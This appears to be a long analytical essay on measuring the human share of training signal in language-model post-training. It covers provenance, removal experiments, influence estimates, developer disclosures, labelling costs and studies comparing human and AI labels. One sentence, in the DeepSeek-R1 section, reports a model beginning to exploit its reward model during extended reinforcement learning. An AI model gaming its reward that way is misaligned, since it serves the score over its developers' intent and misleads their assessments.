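In the invented pipeline, the contractors' comparisons are at 0. The AI comparisons are at 1, because the developer tested the judge. The ten million attempts are at 2, because nobody tested the grader model, which learned from the judge's labels. The average over all events is 1.9. If the developer tested the grader model on a few hundred of the contractors' comparisons, the average would fall to 1.0. Every automated score would then come from a model tested on human labels, so the signal would be indirectly human-verified, but the direct share would still be 0.09%.

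This makes distance easy to improve, perhaps too easy, since a cursory test counts as much as a thorough one. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two of the researchers used 50 comparisons per task to check the judge that scored the finished models. With 50 comparisons, an observed agreement of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 84%. For the separate judge that labelled the training data, the team reports only how consistently it repeated its own verdicts, which isn't a human check by this definition.

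Computing a distance requires provenance records, and these are poor. *OpenDataArena* (2025) represents post-training datasets as a directed graph, with an arrow wherever one dataset inherits from another. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) describes the resulting network as dense and largely undocumented. Both use AI agents to trace datasets back to their sources through the available documentation, and *OpenDataArena* adds human verification of the graph. The documentation is informal and varies between datasets, so missing arrows are likely. Even a complete graph would show only where the data came from, and would also have to record whether a person had read any of it.

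### Training again without the human part

All of these figures describe what went into the model. To find out how much the model depends on human input, a researcher can take that input away, train again and compare:

$$\Delta = B(\text{all signal}) - B(\text{all signal except the human part})$$

*B* is a measured behaviour, such as how often a model admits that it doesn't know an answer. The difference Δ comes closest to measuring dependence because it compares two models that actually exist. A human share of 0.09% is compatible with a large Δ or with none.

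Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, ran this type of experiment on eight datasets for fact checking and question answering. They kept the number of training examples fixed, replaced human examples with ones GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each mixture. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. With 5,000 training examples, including 125 from people was reliably better than including none.

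So no single number can measure dependence on human data. Someone who removed half of that data would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Even the fully synthetic datasets depended on people, because Ashok and May showed GPT-3.5-Turbo examples from the human training data before it wrote its own, and gave it human-written source texts to work from.

The invented pipeline has the same problem. A researcher could delete the 10,000 human comparisons from the training data and keep the judge, but little might change because the developer used some of the same comparisons to approve that judge. Replacing the judge with an untested one would be a stronger experiment, but whoever built the replacement probably trained it on human feedback. Both experiments would also start from a model pretrained on human text, and removing that text would remove the model's ability to write.

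Inputs can also substitute for each other. Suppose a model scores 50 on an honesty test without human or AI labels, 70 with either kind alone, and 72 with both. Deleting both kinds lowers the score by 22 points, but deleting either one alone lowers it by only 2, which suggests that neither matters much. One remedy is to average over the orders in which the labels could have been added. Human labels add 20 points if they come first and 2 if they come second, so they get credit for 11, as do the AI labels. This takes four training runs for two groups of labels, one for each possible subset. Doing the same for 10,000 individual labels would take a number of runs with more than 3,000 digits.

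*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a case in which machine labels substituted for human ones. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 human labels from a public preference dataset, then used it to label the rest. Models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels. A removal experiment that deleted 500 original labels and replaced them using such a probe could easily show no effect, even though every replacement label would derive from human ones.

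Even a straightforward experiment takes many runs, since two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. For *FLOORA* (2026), a small language model for architectural design with 0.6 billion parameters, researchers varied the amount of human feedback from 1,500 to 9,000 examples in six steps and trained three times at each step. Results generally improved with more feedback. But the researchers had collected the feedback in rounds, from successively better versions of the model, so the later examples differed from the earlier ones, and they say their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. A developer of the largest models would have to repeat a far more expensive post-training run several times, and the resulting models would be worse.

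### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution tries to predict what removal would do without actually doing it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) names retraining without a given example as the gold standard, and calls it infeasible because it takes one training run per example. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single finished model. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example *z* on the model's loss for a test example *z′* is

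$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients, written ∇*L*, give the direction of parameter change that alters the loss on each example fastest. *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model, and so how far the parameters would shift if *z* had counted for less. A positive value means *z* helped the model with *z′*.

One could calculate the human share by adding up the influence of all human labels and dividing by the total influence of all labels. But some labels have negative influence. If two human labels have influences of +5 and −4 and an AI label has +1, the human share is 50% using signed values and 90% using absolute values.

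The estimates are unreliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. Because it treats examples one at a time, it can also miss the combined effect of a group. Each of a thousand near-identical labels seems dispensable, even if together they matter. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small language models. They removed all sentences with a certain grammatical pattern or fact from the training text, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and confirmed by retraining that the model no longer learned it. They then checked whether the methods would have identified the removed sentences. On average the methods picked relevant text, but it often lacked the pattern or fact itself, and results varied with the method and model size. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several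 studies in which influence estimates matched the actual effects of deleting or reweighting data only weakly.

Researchers have also started to apply attribution to reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) compares the gradient of each training example with that of a validation set at several points during training. In the invented pipeline, this could identify the graded attempts that shaped the model most. It would not by itself measure the influence of the contractors, whose judgements reached those attempts through the judge and the grader model. That would require tracing influence through both models too, and the errors would add up. For now, attribution is more useful for choosing which groups of data to remove in a real experiment. Researchers also use such experiments to validate attribution. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*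 (2026), a standard test is whether it predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

### One human act, counted three times

The developer could report the 1,000 comparisons it used to test its judge in three places: among the 10,000 labels in its training log, as 1,000 human checks of the judge in a safety report, and as 1,000 human reviews of an AI system's work in a statement on oversight. Each entry would be accurate, but adding them would give 12,000 human acts when people performed only 10,000. The correct total is |*T* ∪ *S* ∪ *O*|, the size of the union of the sets of acts behind the three documents.

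Using one act for several purposes is often sensible, but it can mislead a reader who takes the entries for independent evidence. If the developer had also fine-tuned the judge on those 1,000 comparisons, its agreement with them would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. A milder version of this problem occurs when the developer tries ten instructions for the judge and keeps the one that produces the best agreement with the 1,000 labels, because part of that instruction's score is luck.

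Synthetic copies make the overlap harder to notice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data that protects privacy, warns against training a model on synthetic data and evaluating it on part of the original data, because the test data then resembles the training data. If the originals and the copies both go into training, the model gives them too much weight. A count of the human share would class the originals as human and the copies as AI-made, though both come from the same people's work. The guide recommends recording where each synthetic dataset came from and how it was made.

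### The minimum record

An outsider could compute every measure above from six kinds of record, kept separately for each training stage. The first five are mostly by-products of running the pipeline. The last, the removal experiment, is expensive, though a developer could run it on a smaller model and say so. The grader record is the hardest to reconstruct later, because an old test of a grader is of little use unless someone noted which labels the grader had already seen.

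| What the developer records | What an outsider can compute | Entry for the invented pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Items from each source, and how often training used them | Shares of labels and scoring events | 10,000 human comparisons, 1,000,000 AI comparisons and 10,000,000 graded attempts, each used once |
| Cost of each source, and what it includes | Share of spending | $13,000 for contractors' pay; $10,200 for generating and judging pairs; grading not priced |
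| How often each outcome occurred | Upper limit on information | 95% of attempts passed |
| Each grader's version, its training data, and any test against people, with date, sample size, agreement and whether the labels were new to it | Distance from the last human check | Judge tested on 1,000 new comparisons; grader model untested |
| An identifier for each human act, with all its uses | Number of distinct human acts | 10,000 acts, of which 1,000 had more than one use |
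| Behaviour with and without the human part, and the number of runs | Dependence on human input | No experiment run |

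## How much human input do developers' own accounts show?

Some developers have published partial accounts of human input, mostly item counts, but they count in different units. OpenAI counted prompts for InstructGPT, Meta counted comparisons for Llama 2, and NVIDIA counted annotated items for Nemotron-4. DeepSeek's clearest count for DeepSeek-R1 is of pairs that a model judged. People came to supply a smaller share of the items, but the published figures don't form a single series.

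### Counts from 2022 to 2024

Meta reports 1,418,091 comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023), between 1.2 and 7 times as many as OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 preference prompts, which produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Meta's total is 43 times the number of InstructGPT prompts, but each prompt produced several pairs. The number of human decisions grew by more than the number of pairs, because one ranking yields several pairs, while Meta's annotators judged each pair separately.

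Meta also trained its reward models on open datasets, bringing the printed total to 2,919,326 comparisons (the rows add up to 1,577 more). Over a million came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Anthropic used the same source in 2022, and according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025) it treated up-votes as preferences. Up-votes are human judgements, but the voters weren't applying a developer's guidelines. Another 33,139 comparisons came from Synthetic GPT-J, although Meta headed the whole list "human preference data". The 1.4 million figure is therefore the better count of signal that people checked directly for training reward models.

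Meta paid annotators to write 27,540 demonstrations, including both the prompt and the answer, instead of using millions of third-party examples. Researchers then compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers. The sample was small, but the decision was an early case of people giving up a task because the model could do it.

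A year later, in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA put the human contribution at about 20,000 items, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference tuning. Over 98% of the data for those stages was synthetic, so the total must have exceeded a million items. NVIDIA also took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real users' requests, and mixed them with synthetic prompts in what it calls a balanced ratio. That many requests would hardly fit within the human 2%, so NVIDIA seems to have counted an item as synthetic if a person wrote the question but a model wrote the answer. NVIDIA had a reason to prefer a high synthetic share, since it was releasing these models partly to generate synthetic data and cited the 98% as evidence that they worked.

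The reward model that NVIDIA trained on the 10,000 preference items scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. In 2023, Meta had found that its reward models were still improving after a million comparisons. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. NVIDIA started from a newer and much larger model, and its reward model learned to predict five separate qualities, including correctness and verbosity, while a comparison gives only a winner. The number of human labels may therefore have fallen partly because each label carries more information, and not only because models have replaced human labelers.

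With Llama 3, Meta stopped publishing the total number of human comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only percentages: 82% were general English, 7% coding, 5% multilingual, and 6% reasoning and tools. Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds of post-training. It also generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, and the paper states that "most of our training data is model-generated". Without the total number of comparisons, nobody outside Meta can calculate the human share of the data for coding or any other category.

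Some of Llama 3's training data is also hard to assign to a single category. After choosing the better response, annotators could improve it by editing it or by telling the model what to change. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta took prompts from its annotators, had a model write between 10 and 30 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. A person wrote the prompt in these examples, but the answer is only human-derived.

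Developers also collect more labels than they use. Meta discarded Llama 3 comparisons in which the annotator found one response only slightly or marginally better. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic similarly dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference in 2022. A count of labels can refer to those collected or those used, and the difference could be large because near-ties are common when both responses come from good models.

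*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed account, listing every source of the 939,344 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. At least three of these sources contain text that people wrote for training: No Robots, by expert workers; OpenAssistant, by volunteers; and Aya, a multilingual collection by volunteers fluent in its languages. Together they supply 116,632 prompts, or 12%. Another 100,000 come from WildChat, a record of users' conversations with GPT-4. If these count as human because people typed the questions, the share rises to 23%. About 30% of the prompts are new ones that GPT-4o wrote while adopting invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher.

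The remaining prompts, nearly half of the total, came mostly from existing datasets. FLAN v2, for example, contributes 89,982 prompts from a compilation of older language tasks, and a reader would have to trace each task to find out who had checked its answers. This is possible because Lambert and colleagues released all the data. They reviewed each public dataset by hand before choosing it, but that doesn't show that anyone checked the individual items.

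A large synthetic dataset can also start from a small amount of human writing. The Tülu team wrote 33 examples to teach the model to follow precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. GPT-4o expanded these into 29,980 pairs of instructions and responses, about 900 for each original. The team also repeated 24 fixed prompts ten times each, so they appear as 240 in the training mix.

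| Model and date | What people supplied | What models or programs supplied | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | Answers to about 13,000 prompts; rankings for about 33,000 | Reward-model scores on about 31,000 prompts | Prompts |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations; 1,418,091 comparisons | Reward-model scores | Items and pairs |
| Nemotron-4, June 2024 | About 20,000 annotated items | Over 98% of fine-tuning and preference data | Items, and a share of items |
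| Llama 3, July 2024 | Comparisons in six rounds, given as percentages by subject | Most training data, including over 2.7 million coding examples | Shares within the human data; synthetic items |
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | At least 116,632 prompts written for training; 100,000 from real users | About 285,000 new persona prompts; synthetic preference data | Prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Guidelines for labelling 106,000 responses as safe or unsafe | 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3 | Prompts and pairs |
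| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Bug reports, fixes and tests behind 24,667 coding tasks | 50,275 search tasks and 4,417 general tasks | Tasks |

### DeepSeek-R1 and the recipes of 2026

DeepSeek came closest to removing human labels with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at every question. Simple rules scored all 5.3 million attempts by checking the final answer, running tests and checking the format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says this shows that a model can learn to reason without human-labelled examples of reasoning.

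That claim covers the reasoning but not the answers. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, so the set must have held about 208,000, each with a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek mentions problems from coding competitions, for which people normally write the tests. If people supplied most of the answer keys, R1-Zero relied on several times as many human-checked items as InstructGPT, which had labels for about 46,000 prompts. R1-Zero's human share would be zero if only preference labels counted, but it could be near 100% if indirectly human-verified rewards counted too.

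DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 for general use, so it needed a training signal for questions without a checkable answer. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which the two responses' average scores clearly differed. For safety, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. In describing this dataset, DeepSeek doesn't say whether humans, AI or both labelled the responses.

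In the final reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used these learned rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model when training with them continued for longer. Models wrote most of the fine-tuning data used before that stage. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the data included about 600,000 reasoning examples that an earlier version of the model had written and that had passed a correctness check. About 200,000 other examples came from DeepSeek-V3 or from the data used to fine-tune it, so their human share depends on how DeepSeek built that older dataset.

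Even a label that a developer calls human may now involve a model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the researchers gave LLM judges up to eight labelled examples and the same guideline as their human annotators, after deleting its sentences about using language models. The human version evidently addressed whether and how annotators could consult one. If an annotator asks a model which answer is right and then agrees with it, the label still counts as human, but the person may have added little.

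For 2026 models, descriptions of the training stages are easier to find than figures on who supplied the training signal. Lambert and Timbers outline the stages for several models. Kimi K2.5 went from fine-tuning on text to reinforcement learning on text and images together. GLM-5 had separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. MAI-Thinking-1 combined three specialist models by fine-tuning on their written reasoning, and Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teacher models. Olmo 3, from late 2025, kept the three training steps of Tülu 3 in two of its branches.

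The source of the signal isn't clear from these stage names. "Supervised fine-tuning" used contractors' answers for InstructGPT, a mixture of human and synthetic answers for Nemotron-4, and answers from specialised models for MiMo-V2-Flash. The source isn't clear from the gains at each stage either. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 gained most from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from supervised fine-tuning, but experts or models could have written the graders used in either stage. If an outline doesn't mention annotators, the human share is unknown, not necessarily zero.

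For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek filtered mass-produced automatic text and templated pages from its web data because it worried that they would degrade the model. The pretraining corpus still came to more than 32 trillion tokens. The same model later learned from more than ten specialist teachers, so a developer can filter low-quality automatic text from pretraining data and still rely on model output later in training.

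### Spending on people

Spending on human labellers can rise even as their share of the labels shrinks. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the estimated 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the cost of computation for leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The companies' combined revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

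The revenues in this ratio include the vendors' profits and sales to every customer for every purpose, while the computing cost covers only the final training run of each model, not the earlier experiments or the building of data centres. The estimate therefore supports the claim that human data is a large expense, but doesn't show that developers spend more on people than on computation overall.

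Zhu and Kang also estimate the ratio for two individual models. The computation for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning cost about $500,000, and the training used about 140,000 samples. At $100 per sample, an assumed price for human work, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Zhu and Kang acknowledge, however, that the samples could have come from another model. The data would cost more than the computation at any price above about $3.60 per sample, which is cheap for expert work but very expensive for model output. The result therefore depends on how much of the data people made, which is unknown.

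The example does show how spending can rise while the number of items falls. At the rough crowdworker price of $1.30 per comparison used earlier, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $1.8 million. A tenth as many expert items at $100 each would cost $14 million.

Growth figures for this market need even more caution. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. Scale AI earned about $870 million in revenue in 2024, and circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* gives $1.2 billion for Surge AI. If these two companies had grown 88-fold, their combined 2023 revenue would have been about $24 million, which is implausibly low for a market that size. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any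 company before it, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

The 2026 figures are fragmentary. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese AI developers. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualised revenue from Chinese customers, while Mercor reportedly got 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them. Annualised revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so it can overstate income from contracts that start and stop. The companies also have an interest in showing strong demand, and most of the figures come from press reports. A rising valuation, such as Mercor's $10 billion, reflects what investors expect the company to earn and doesn't measure how much human judgement goes into any model.

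Revenue can also grow without more human work. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it to a second customer costs almost nothing, and ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay four or five times more for exclusive rights. Suppose a vendor pays experts $100,000 to write the rubrics for an environment, then sells it to five developers for $200,000 each. The developers spend $1 million on "human data", though the experts did the work only once. If one developer had bought exclusive rights for $1 million, total spending would be the same, but four fewer models would be trained on that work.

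### From labels to rubrics and environments

People in the industry often say that human work is moving from judging outputs to writing rubrics and building environments. Vendors' products partly support this. Some environments, such as the one in ChinaTalk's slide-deck example, come with expert-written rubrics, and Surge AI advertises environments made by the experts behind its work for leading developers. But such advertising reflects what the vendor wants to sell and doesn't show how its experts divide their time.

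But people still judge individual outputs. circe, who trains language models, says a friend produced mathematical data for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, while at university. He wrote a problem with a single final answer, and a model tried to construct the reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning went wrong, he marked the first faulty line and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there. A sound solution usually took three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem and answer.

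This work is also labelling of outputs, but it differs from choosing between two responses because the friend also set the task and located the error. Each finished item therefore contains far more human information than a preference label. The pay reflects the harder work, but the average is lower than the advertised $50 an hour. About half of the assigned tasks were reviews at $25 an hour, so someone who split their time evenly would average $37.50. People earned nothing for writing a problem that the model solved quickly. That rule directs their effort to what the model can't yet do, but it also means that a count of purchased items omits some of their work.

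circe's essay concerns one worker on one platform, so it can't show how common such work is. It does show that correcting outputs continued alongside the newer work. The clearest trend across these accounts is that people keep moving to tasks that models do badly. Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them in 2023, for that reason. Experts then took on hard problems, corrections and rubrics. No developer or vendor mentioned here has published the hours spent on each, and without those, nobody can say whether labelling has declined or whether other human work has grown around it.

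When people move from comparisons to rubric writing, the human share of labels falls even if the amount of human work stays the same. Someone who spends an hour on 30 comparisons adds 30 human labels, but spending that hour on a rubric adds none.

### Closed models and disclosure rules

Developers rarely release the data that would settle these questions. Lambert and colleagues note that on 20 November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Those 50 included models whose weights anyone could download.

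Developers of closed models acknowledge using human work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors, along with data that Anthropic generated internally. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither passage gives amounts, so the human share could be almost anything above zero. Anthropic also states that Claude ranks answers against its constitution, which confirms that AI feedback is in use but not how much.

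Disclosure rules require somewhat more. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. They must give the number of data points (general ranges are enough), describe the types of labels, and state whether they used synthetic data generation. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the training summaries required by the EU's AI Act has a section on synthetic data, where developers name the models that generated it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard, covers labour. Its first edition, in 2023, scored developers on whether they disclosed where in the data pipeline people worked, who employed them, in which countries and for what wages.

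A developer could answer all of these questions fully without revealing what share of its training input came from people. A developer whose data is 98% synthetic and one whose data is 2% synthetic would both answer yes to California's question. Developers can list the models that generated data without stating how much they generated, and the stages where people worked without stating how many judgements they made. The questions are also mainly about datasets and the workers who produce them. An automated grader's scores during reinforcement learning may never become part of a dataset, so most of the scoring events in a modern pipeline could fall outside the rules. NVIDIA disclosed more about the human share than these rules require when it stated briefly in 2024 that it had used about 20,000 human-annotated items and synthesised over 98% of its data.

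## Do models trained on AI labels turn out worse than models trained on human labels?

NVIDIA's reliance on 98% synthetic data would have been a poor choice if human labels had produced a much better model. The most direct test is to train two copies of a model, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and have people compare their outputs. Researchers at Google did this in 2023 and found little difference. Most later studies have used another model to judge the outputs, which makes their results harder to interpret.

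### The same responses with different labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues started with pairs of responses that people had already compared: summaries of Reddit posts from an OpenAI dataset, and conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model, and asked people to judge the outputs.

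| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Response rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from a tie.

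A tie can also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Wilson Lee, 2026) found that the margins in most comparisons in large preference datasets are too small to detect without far more judgements than researchers usually collect. Google's raters ranked about 2,000 sets of responses across all the experiments. If 700 of those applied to one comparison, an observed win rate of 50% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 46% to 54%. Google's study therefore rules out a large disadvantage for AI labels on these tasks, but not a small one.

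The tie is still surprising, because on new helpfulness pairs the reward model trained on AI labels picked the response people preferred 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Part of that gap may arise because the test labels came from the same dataset as the human training labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may not predict how useful it is for training another model.

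They compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, although they estimated that a human label cost $0.67, about eleven times as much as an AI label at $0.06. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still cites this study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpfulness and summarisation, with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus a $13,000 tier for human data only. They priced each human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on a 2022 project that cost at least $60,000 and collected about 45,000 items from crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers. At that price, $100 bought 76 human-labelled pairs, compared with about 9,800 synthetic pairs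 for helpfulness or about half as many for summarisation.

Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, then trained on preference pairs using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate reward model. For each of 2,048 test prompts, an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the model's answer with the one people had preferred in the original dataset. The win rate is how often the judge chose the model's answer.

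Synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset at every matched budget. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Spending more added little, and at $1,000 Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Up to $1,000 of human data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset barely changed the models. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo didn't.

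On summarisation, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data improved Qwen more than any amount of human data tested, including 12,000 human-labelled pairs that cost $15,600. Small amounts of human data made the model worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human-labelled pairs, then recovered to 42% with 6,000 and reached 53% with 12,000.

These results compare whole datasets, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the labels. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data also had new prompts and responses, written by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1. The human summarisation data dates from 2020 and consists largely of summaries by models of that time. A model that imitates the preferred summaries also picks up their faults, whether a human or an AI chose them. The study is therefore more useful for deciding which dataset to buy than for measuring what a human label adds.

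The human datasets also differed greatly. Training on Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse. This happened even when the researchers used only one pair per post from four question-and-answer forums and required one comment to score more than twice as high as the other. Reddit users also upvote jokes and comments they happen to see, and a forum comment doesn't read like an assistant's answer. HelpSteer3's annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines, and models trained on their labels improved steadily as the budget grew.

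Developers may also be able to train better models with the human labels they already have. Standard training treats a 3–2 vote among annotators just like a 5–0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to pairs of responses on which annotators disagree. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote has a consistency score of 1 and a 3–2 vote has a score of about 0.03. They report better results than with standard methods, so comparisons that use raw crowd labels may understate how well models trained on human labels can perform. But the method assumes each pair has one true preference, so it can rate an annotator with unusual but legitimate tastes as unreliable.

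Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. On average, nearly all the mixtures did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from adding AI labels to human ones. Both teams pooled the data, so their results don't cover schemes that give people and models different work.

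### When a model picks the winner

In Banerjee and colleagues' study, Qwen-3-32B labelled the synthetic pairs and gpt-oss-20b judged whether training on them had worked. If models share preferences that people lack, synthetic data could score better by matching those preferences. The researchers reduced this risk by using models from different developers.

However, the researchers told both models to give coverage, accuracy and coherence more weight than polished prose when assessing summaries. The people who labelled the 2020 dataset never saw those instructions. The judge also had to mark down any summary longer than the original post. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, against 92 for those trained on synthetic data, so the models trained on human data may have lost some comparisons because of this rule and not because ordinary readers would like their summaries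 less.

Two researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. They used the same instructions as the judge, so the check tests whether the judge applies those instructions as two researchers would, not whether most readers would prefer the same summaries.

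Agreement of around 75% is good enough to rank models if the judge's errors are random. Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so a model that people prefer 60% of the time would score 55%, but better models would still tend to score higher. Errors that depend on style can distort the ranking. Suppose people prefer each of two models to the reference answer half the time, and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time on each. If every error favours the model trained on AI labels and counts against the other, the judge will report win rates of 75% and 25%.

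That is an extreme case, but even a much milder version could produce the 13-point gap between Llama's best synthetic and human results on summarisation. To rule it out, researchers would need human judgements for each data source separately, and many more than 50. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarisation comparisons. The helpfulness results are therefore less likely to depend on one judge's biases, but the second judge belongs to the same model family as the labeller and may have similar biases.

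The results may also not carry over to frontier models. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarise before training, so much of their early improvement may have come from learning what a summary looks like, which they could learn from any tidy set of examples. Frontier developers usually need labels that distinguish between two good answers. The labeller in this study was about four times as large as the models being trained, and frontier developers may have no stronger model to use for labelling.

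A stronger labeller may not be essential, though. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller no larger than the model being trained, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeller. Banerjee and colleagues note that a better generator could improve the best results achievable with synthetic data, so their own results could be wrong in either direction.

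Human evaluation of current models would settle more of this question, but none of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats Google's design. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts and four LLM judges voted separately on the same 150 pairs of responses. This is useful for comparing human and AI verdicts, but not for comparing models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels, because each pair came from one model before and after training.

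### Sending people only some of the cases

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for the pairs on which a human label would help most. They had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and looked for pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label. Disagreement suggests that the label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, or that the pair has no clear feature to learn from. They reversed the labels where the conflict was strongest, and had people label pairs from the group with the next strongest conflict. They then duplicated the human labels in the training data so that the easy cases wouldn't outweigh them, dropped many doubtful AI labels, and repeated the process.

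They then trained models on the resulting datasets. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, preferred each model's answers to the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Anthropic conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
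| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels on random pairs helped much less than the same number on targeted pairs. Without human labels, five rounds of the cycle raised the reward model's accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%, but with them it reached 87.7%. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the targeted labels beat all-human labels because their method filters out noisy labels.

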